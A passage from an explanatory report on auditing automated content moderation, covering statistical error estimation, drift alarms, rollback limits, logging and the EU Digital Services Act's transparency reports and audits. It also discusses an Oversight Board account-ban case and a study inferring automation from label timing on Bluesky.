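Here r is the share of violations the model recognises and f is the share of harmless content it wrongly flags. If true prevalence is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is only 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the truth. A platform that knows r and f can reverse the calculation:

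true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

But such a small f is hard to measure. If experts check the model on 2,000 harmless posts, they can expect about two false alarms but might, by chance, see none or five.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI in measuring prevalence as well. If the measuring model shares the enforcement system's blind spots, both would miss the same coded phrases, and measured prevalence would stay low while abuse spread. Pinterest keeps its labelling model independent of its enforcement models and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

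### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a model to label a large sample and experts to correct the model's average error:

estimate = average model label in the large sample + average of (expert label − model label) where experts also judged

Suppose a second model audits 100,000 randomly drawn decisions and marks 1.2% as errors. Experts judge a random 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions and find 15 errors. The model marked 26 of the same 2,000, including 13 of the experts' 15. In this sample, it therefore overstates the error rate by 11 in 2,000, or 0.55 percentage points. Subtracting this from 1.2% gives a corrected estimate of 0.65%.

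| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0.75% | ±0.38 |
| Experts and model, full weight | 0.65% | ±0.38 |
| Experts and model, half weight | 0.70% | ±0.29 |

At full weight, the 100,000 extra labels do not narrow the margin of error. According to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), when errors are rare, the margin shrinks only if the number of posts on which the model and the experts disagree is smaller than the number of errors the experts find. Here both numbers are 15. With a less accurate model, the margin would be wider than with experts alone, a risk that *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also describes.

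Giving the model's labels a weight of one half in both parts of the formula produces a margin of error that would otherwise take about 3,400 expert judgments. The platform should choose the weight from earlier data, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Otherwise, it could pick whichever weight made its results look best.

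*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind the original method. The posts that experts judge must come from the same population as the rest, so labels from the review queue, which holds only disputed cases, are unsuitable. The model must not have been trained on those posts, because it would then look more accurate than it is and the margin of error would be too small. The model also needs complete inputs for every case, which a video without a transcript may not provide. The method corrects the model only against the experts' judgments, so any mistake the experts and the model share stays in the estimate.

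### Alarms for drift

A platform that audits continuously will want an alarm when the error rate rises, but ordinary statistical tests are meant for a single look at the data. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test after each new observation, and the test raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Zhang and colleagues use limits that remain valid however often someone checks them. Their alarm goes off when:

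lowest plausible error rate since launch > highest plausible error rate at the start + tolerance

The tolerance is how much deterioration the platform has decided to accept. The method combines human and model labels. Its tests covered image recognition, language models and telecommunications, but not moderation.

Its weakness for a moderation system is that it averages everything since launch. Suppose the error rate stays at 0.5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 2%, and the alarm is set to go off when the average exceeds 1%. Even with perfect measurement, the average takes another 25 weeks to pass that level. If the platform restarted the average every 12 weeks, it would detect the change within about five weeks of the jump, although each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

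Pinterest compares weekly averages and alerts a staff member when prevalence shifts by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, that threshold is typically 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Before accepting the change as real, Pinterest relabels the same posts and sends experts the ones that affect the estimate most. If the labelling model caused the shift, Pinterest corrects the figures for the affected days.

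### An old test set beside a fresh one

When measured errors rise, the cause may be the posts, the system or the people judging it. A platform can narrow this down by running the system on a fixed set of old posts with reference labels as well as on a fresh random sample.

| Old test set | Fresh sample | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Worse | New language, topics or ways of evading the system |
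| Worse | Worse | A change in the model, its prompt or its thresholds |
| Worse | Same or better | An update that lost old knowledge while learning new cases |

This assumes that auditors judge the fresh sample as they did before. To check that, the platform can give the auditors seeded cases too. Because those posts stay the same, a change in the verdicts on them means the auditors are judging differently.

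Li tested this idea on the AI models that companies use to grade chatbots' answers and summaries. When the grading model changed version without notice, the fixed cases identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When its instructions became stricter, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on chatbots' answers and in all 240 on summaries. If the grader isn't given fixed cases often enough, a change in its standards may set off the alarm about the system before the fixed cases reveal the cause.

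Changes to reviewer training helped push up Meta's prevalence figures in two quarters of 2025. If the same reviewers had judged a fixed set of posts before and after the changes, Meta could have measured how much of each rise came from the reviewers' new standards. Reviewers may remember posts they have seen, though, so the set needs to be large enough for each of them to see only part of it at a time.

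### After a new model or rule

The platform should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the thresholds or the rule. It should also ask outside suppliers to keep the model version fixed, because they can otherwise replace the model without notice. When the model that supplies the risk scores for sampling changes, Dobi and colleagues check the results by calculating prevalence with both the old and new scores. The weights correct for how the posts were drawn, so the two estimates should agree and only their margins of error should differ.

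Errors need to be measured often, and separately for each version of the system, because a quarterly total can obscure a short fault. If a fault like Meta's bug of late 2025 doubled wrongful removals for two days, it would raise the quarter's total by only about 2%.

### Languages and groups

In a language with 1,000 posts a day, the low-risk sample from the example would include about two posts. If the system decided one of them wrongly, that would count as 450 errors, nearly half of the language's posts that day. This doesn't harm the estimate for the whole platform, but it makes the estimate for the language useless.

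Each small language therefore needs its own sample. If the platform checked 300 randomly chosen decisions in a language each week and found no errors, the error rate would probably be below 1%. The platform could sample known dialects and communities in the same way.

Appeals are a poor substitute for these samples. Agarwal and colleagues note that any check based on appeals gives less protection to groups who appeal less. If speakers of one dialect rarely appeal because they expect to lose, the system can wrongly remove many of their posts and still have few decisions reversed. If a small language has only one reviewer, someone else should do the audit so that she isn't checking her own decisions.

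### When people should take decisions back

Meta says it continuously evaluates every model it deploys, watches for unexpected changes in performance and can quickly adjust a model. It does not say how bad the results would have to be before people resumed making the decisions. As in the gradual rollout, a platform should write down the limits for this in advance, based on human reviewers' error rates for the same language and rule.

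| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals are clearly above the limit | People confirm removals before they take effect |
| Missed violations are clearly above the limit | More posts go to reviewers |
| Successful appeals alone exceed the limit for wrongful removals | People confirm removals, without waiting for an audit |
| An update does worse on the old test set | The previous version returns |
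| The audit is too small or too late to detect a failure | People decide until there is a proper audit |

"Clearly above" means that the lower end of the 95% interval exceeds the limit. With the last row included, a platform can't pass by failing to check for errors.

Many audits will not show clearly whether the error rate is above the limit. If the limit is 1% and auditors find three errors in 300 decisions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For actions that are mild and easy to reverse, such as showing a post to fewer people, the platform could let the system continue while auditors judge more cases. For account closures, it should return the decisions to people until audits show that the error rate is within the limit, because a mistake can take away someone's livelihood.

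A platform can take decisions back without returning to full human review by letting the system keep searching for posts and having people approve each removal it proposes. At 4,000 proposed removals a day, this would take about 30 reviewers if each could judge 130 posts a day, or about 100 if harder cases limited each to 40. A platform that hasn't kept enough reviewers can't use this remedy, whatever its audit finds.

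### What the platform must keep

The quality of an audit depends on the platform's records. For each decision the system makes, the platform should log the action and time, the model's score, the thresholds, and the versions of the model, prompt and rule. If a person was involved, the log should also identify the reviewer by a code and record whether the reviewer saw the model's verdict before deciding.

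For each sampled decision, the platform must also keep a copy of the content and the decision's chance of being sampled. Those chances are needed to turn 105 errors in 4,000 decisions into an estimate of 4,750 errors. Pinterest stores the sampling weights, the model's labels and the relevant versions for every daily run, so staff can trace any published figure back to the posts used to calculate it.

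The platform should link each appeal record to the original decision and note whether it reversed that decision because it was wrong, because new evidence arrived or as a favour. It also needs to know how many removals were open to appeal. Agarwal and colleagues would have the platform record its targets and sampling rules before anyone sees the results, then give each group of decisions a verdict that distinguishes "no finding" from "uninformative".

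These logs contain private and sometimes illegal material, so the platform has to restrict access and delete the content after a set period, which should be longer than both the appeal window and the audit. The counts, versions and sampling probabilities are far less sensitive, and the platform can keep them for years to compare one model with the next.

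## Scrutiny from outside the platform

Platforms hold nearly all the evidence about how their moderation systems perform. Outsiders rely on what the company publishes, what users and staff tell them and, on a few open networks, the decisions themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act is the most ambitious attempt to make platforms disclose more.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must disclose whether software found the post and whether software played a part in the decision. The platform also sends a copy, without personal data, to a public database.

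Under Article 20, the user can complain through the platform's own appeals system. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means. Under a loose reading, one employee could still supervise thousands of automated rejections and open only a few.

Article 15 requires regular public reports, though small firms are mostly exempt. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3*, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The phrase doesn't define an error, so a platform could count successful appeals, disagreements with its experts or something else. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also break the accuracy figures down by language, and Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit every year.

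*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made the main recent change to the reports by introducing standard templates, which platforms first used for the second half of 2025. The templates include fields for accuracy, precision and recall, so outsiders can now compare the platforms' figures.

### 630 million statements of reasons

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the new reports with the public database for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, which sent the database 630 million statements in six months. Each statement gives dates, categories and the degree of automation, but not the post. Readers can see that TikTok called 91% of its decisions fully automated, but can't judge whether any of them were right. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) adds that the database has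 no language data. The database also leaves out missed violations, because platforms submit statements only when they take action.

Even the reported degree of automation is unreliable. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation but dated them to the day the user posted the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automated moderation.

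The platforms' own counts also often differ from those in the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against content that broke its rules, not counting advertisements, but the database holds about 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions and sent none to the database. The database holds only copies of the explanations sent to users, so users may still have received proper ones, but outsiders cannot check that from the public record.

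### Nine sets of error rates

The platforms' accuracy figures look impressive at first. The last column of this table is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the paper.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among the tested cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | about 1% |
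| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

If the three measures describe the same cases, they reveal how common violations were among them:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall / precision − 2 × recall)

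The numerator is the share of all cases that the system got wrong, and the denominator is the number of mistakes of both kinds per violation.

About 96% of the cases in TikTok's test must have been violations, although the company removes only around 0.4% of the videos that users publish. It apparently tested its system on content that was already under suspicion. Flagging every case would have been about 96% accurate, compared with 91.8% for TikTok's system.

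Facebook's cases look much more like ordinary traffic. If 40 of 10,000 posts break a rule, a system with Facebook's precision and recall makes about 20 mistakes, nearly all of them missed violations. Its accuracy is 99.8%, which rounds to 100% even though it misses almost half of the violations. A reader who compared recall alone would conclude that TikTok's system finds a far larger share of violations than Facebook's, but TikTok may have given its system an easier test.

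The rows for YouTube and Snapchat make little sense. A recall of 0.15% means that YouTube's tools find 15 of every 10,000 violations, yet in 2020 software was the first to flag about 95% of the videos that YouTube removed. The company may have counted only some kinds of automated decision, or made a mistake. Snapchat reported an accuracy of 84%, which is inconsistent with its precision and recall, because accuracy can't be lower than precision plus recall minus one, which for Snapchat is 89%.

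The breakdown by language is even patchier. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, so their figures for Belgium combine Dutch, French and German. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Meta's figures also differ between its own publications. It has told the public that more than 87% of Instagram removals worldwide were correct in the third quarter of 2025, and told the EU that its automated tools had a precision of 97% there in the second half of the year. Both can be true, because the figures cover different places, periods and kinds of decision. But a journalist could use either one to calculate an error rate for Instagram.

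The reports are still an improvement on what came before. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy notes that Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter, and successful appeals more than doubled. Outsiders could not tell how many of the removals were wrong, and Davy considered the accuracy figures published under Article 15 at the time essentially meaningless. The new templates at least reveal Facebook's recall of 52%, a type of figure companies rarely volunteer.

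### What the auditors checked

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed the first 19 audits under Article 37, which appeared in late 2024. EY carried out about half of them, and Deloitte and KPMG most of the rest. Each platform chose and paid its auditor, though the law forbids fees that depend on the result.

Twelve of the 19 services, including TikTok and YouTube, passed their audits on Article 15. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat complied in part, while X, Booking.com and Zalando failed. LinkedIn's auditor could not reach a conclusion.

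Passing an audit is weak evidence that a platform moderates well. The EU's audit rules require auditors to check that a report contains no "material error", but do not define the term. Auditors who follow the rules check whether the published figures fairly reflect the company's records. A platform could therefore pass even if it truthfully reported that half of its removals were wrong.

The auditors' methods were also fairly undemanding. Zornetta found that they interviewed staff and checked samples against internal data, but relied heavily on the platforms' own documents. Few systematically compared a platform's report with its entries in the public database, the check that later revealed YouTube's missing 30 million actions.

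In at least one case, an auditor and the regulator disagreed. FTI Consulting found that X gave researchers proper access to its public data, although the European Commission's preliminary charges had already accused X of failing to do so. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches that included obstructing this access. Auditors gave no verdict on 14 requirements for Facebook and 14 for Instagram because the Commission was investigating them. An official investigation can therefore leave an audit without a verdict on the requirements that most need checking.

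The audits could nevertheless become far more useful without a new law. The Act already gives auditors a right to the data and premises they need, and confidentiality must not get in the way of their work. Davy points to another route in Article 40, which lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. These researchers could ask for the error measurements a company uses to run its systems.

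### The Oversight Board's request and its account-ban case

In March 2026, Aswad and colleagues, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, asked Meta to publish its test results. They also requested the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and regular audits based on how the models perform in actual use. They offered to have the Board assess the systems independently. In their statement, they mentioned no power to enforce these requests.

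In June the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent account ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban but was more troubled by Meta's failure to review either threat promptly. The journalist had to contact Meta employees she knew, and complain twice, before anyone dealt with the threats.

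The case itself involved missed violations and a ban that followed human review. The evidence about automated bans came from public comments. The Board received more than 750 eligible comments, many from people who said that Meta had banned them without an explanation they understood or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these accounts anecdotal and did not investigate whether the bans were right.

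MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that the Board "recommended" a dashboard for users, and quotes Meta as promising to review the Board's recommendations. But the decision states that it contains no formal recommendations to Meta because the case is a pilot. Instead, it sets out guiding principles for the whole industry, and the Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

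One principle is that companies should tell users what part automation played in reviewing their content and in imposing the penalty. Another is that appeals should be effective, which the Oversight Board writes they are not if companies "run the same decision through the same automated process". Users should be able to give written reasons, and companies should prioritise human review in "edge cases". This standard is weaker than Article 20, which requires staff to supervise the outcome of every complaint, and it lets companies decide which cases count as edge cases.

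The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they ban, under which rules, and in which regions and languages. Its list doesn't include an error rate, so readers could learn that bans in one language had tripled, but not whether the extra bans were justified.

### EFF's proposals and the case for secrecy

York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, make eight recommendations on behalf of EFF. They say companies should use automation to help moderators rather than replace them, disclose when they use it, and have people decide appeals promptly. Companies should also audit their systems and outside suppliers for bias, especially in neglected languages and conflict zones, and publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. Lawmakers should neither require automated moderation nor dictate technical choices in order to favour particular kinds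 of speech.

The first proposal is the hardest to carry out. If it means a person must approve every removal, people at TikTok would have to check about 2 million a day. The proposal on appeals would take much less work, since only a small share of users appeal. EFF also asks companies to audit themselves, but does not propose giving outsiders a sample of decisions. Yet its best example of a language problem came from leaked internal Meta documents, which showed that the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time".

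Platforms usually defend secrecy by citing evasion, privacy and trade secrets. The risk of evasion is a good reason to hide exact thresholds and lists of banned phrases, since spammers would use them. It is not a good reason to hide error rates, because knowing that a system misses 12% of scams does not help anyone disguise one. Privacy justifies keeping removed posts from the public, but auditors bound to confidentiality can still see them. Trade secrets may cover a model's design, but its error rate reveals very little about how to copy it.

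Facebook has also argued that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures. Davy reports that the company gave this answer in 2019 to experts it had commissioned, who wanted it to publish precision and recall. The objection has some merit, but a platform can report disputed cases separately, and Meta now publishes a precision figure.

Secrecy also weakens the public debate. Kayyali writes that platform staff often tell civil society groups they don't understand how platforms work, after the platforms have refused to provide details.

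### Inferring automation from speed on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes every label that its moderation service attaches to a post, with the time it was attached. Most labels hide a post or put a warning on it, and users can change what many of them do. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) used this record to estimate which decisions software makes.

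The service applied 15.7 million labels to posts in 2025, and the researchers could still retrieve the posts behind 10.7 million of them. For each of these labels, they measured the time between the post's creation and the label's appearance, leaving out posts with impossible or very old dates. They assumed that software applied the labels that appeared within seconds in large numbers, and that delays of hours or days suggested people were involved. The last column gives the company's own figures from Bluesky (2026).

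| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Applied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds | 1.1 to 2.9 seconds | 1% |
| Pornography | 5.5 seconds | 2.8 to 9.8 seconds | 1% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 4.6 to 33.9 seconds | 18% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7 to 19 seconds | 8% |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 7.3 to 9.7 hours | not given |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4 to 15.7 days | 100% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6 to 20.5 days | 100% |
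| Sexual drawings | 10.8 days | 1.3 to 43.1 days | 0% |
| Intolerant | 13 days | 4 to 47 days | 100% |

The method separates manual labels from mostly automated ones well. The median delay is more than a week for every label that Bluesky says it applies entirely by hand, and seconds for the mostly automated labels, except the one for sexual drawings. Few outside estimates of automation can be checked against a company's own numbers.

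Labels for sexual drawings are the exception. They take 11 days, although Bluesky says it applies none of them by hand. Singh and colleagues found the likely reason in an earlier Bluesky report, where the company said it mostly used this label when an artist appealed because software had mistaken a drawing for pornography. People review every appeal at Bluesky, so a person probably made the decision even though the company counts the label as automated.

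A long delay can also have causes other than human judgment. When somebody reports a user-made list on Bluesky, software checks the title for abuse and hides the list automatically. The delay then measures how long somebody took to report the list. The study covers posts, not lists, but any automated check that waits for a report would look like human review by this method. Delays also grow when reviewers have a backlog, as Bluesky's did in early 2025. If software flags a post within seconds and a person confirms it a week later, the delay doesn't reveal the software's part in the decision.

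The researchers too readily place the label on these takedowns among those with more human oversight. Half of the delays fall within a window of less than two and a half hours, which is very narrow for people working through a varied queue. The study also found only about 31,000 distinct posts among some 210,000 takedowns, so a moderator may have judged a spam message once and let software remove thousands of copies.

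Speed also doesn't show whether a decision was right, so the researchers judged posts themselves. They agreed with the labels on 83.7% of 1,000 posts. Majumdar and colleagues, whose team shares several members with this one, reported the same result. Agreement was 90.3% for the mostly automated labels and 75.5% for those that involve people more. It was only 50.9% for "rude", but nearly all of those posts were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the rest of the conversation.

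The sample contained about 111 posts for each of nine labels, although Bluesky uses some labels far more than others. Weighting the results by how often each label appears raises the agreement from 83.7% to about 95%, because pornography is by far the most common label and the researchers agreed with every use of it in the sample. The weighted figure, which isn't in the paper, better describes the typical label, while the 83.7% reflects the difficult labels more.

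The researchers also judged 1,000 random posts and considered 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of these, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could be from about 9% to 42%. Ten of the 27 were of kinds that software usually handles, and it had caught six. Moderators had caught none of the other 17, probably because they mostly see what users report.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for the causes of missed violations. Bluesky buys scores for its images from the company Hive and has published the code that turns the scores into labels. For example, an image gets the self-harm label if its self-harm score is at least 0.96. The researchers took 336 labelled posts with one image each and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. The published rules would have flagged 47 of these unlabelled posts. The researchers judged 36 of the rest to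 be harmful. Of those 36, 22 had a relevant score below the threshold, and the other 14 had high scores that no rule used.

The scores show that lower thresholds might catch the 22 posts, while the 14 need new rules. Without the scores, an outsider would have known only that Bluesky missed these posts. The published rules would flag the 47 posts that Bluesky left alone, so the live system may differ from the published code, which dates from 2024.

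This openness also carries the risk that platforms warn about. Hive lets developers score up to 100 images a day, so someone could adjust an image until it scores 0.95 and then post it. The study doesn't report whether anyone does this.

### What outside auditors would need

To measure errors on a closed platform, auditors would first need a random sample of all its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. They should draw the sample themselves, because one picked by the company may resemble TikTok's, in which nearly every case was a violation. They should draw it after the period they are examining has ended, so that the company cannot know the cases in advance and treat them with special care. Auditors could also collect some public posts on their own and check that each one appears in the list they sample from.

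Auditors would need the model's confidence score for each decision and the thresholds in force at the time. As on Bluesky, these show whether the system made a mistake with a score close to the threshold or with full confidence. They also let auditors check the model's calibration.

They would also need the rest of the log that a platform should keep for its own audits, especially the model version behind each decision. Without the version, a yearly average could mix results from a good system and a bad one without accurately describing either. The log would also show whether a person took part in each decision, which the Bluesky researchers could only guess from the delay.

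Most of all, auditors need the content itself, with the conversation around it and in a language they understand. They can prove little from 630 million records in the EU's database because those records don't include the posts.
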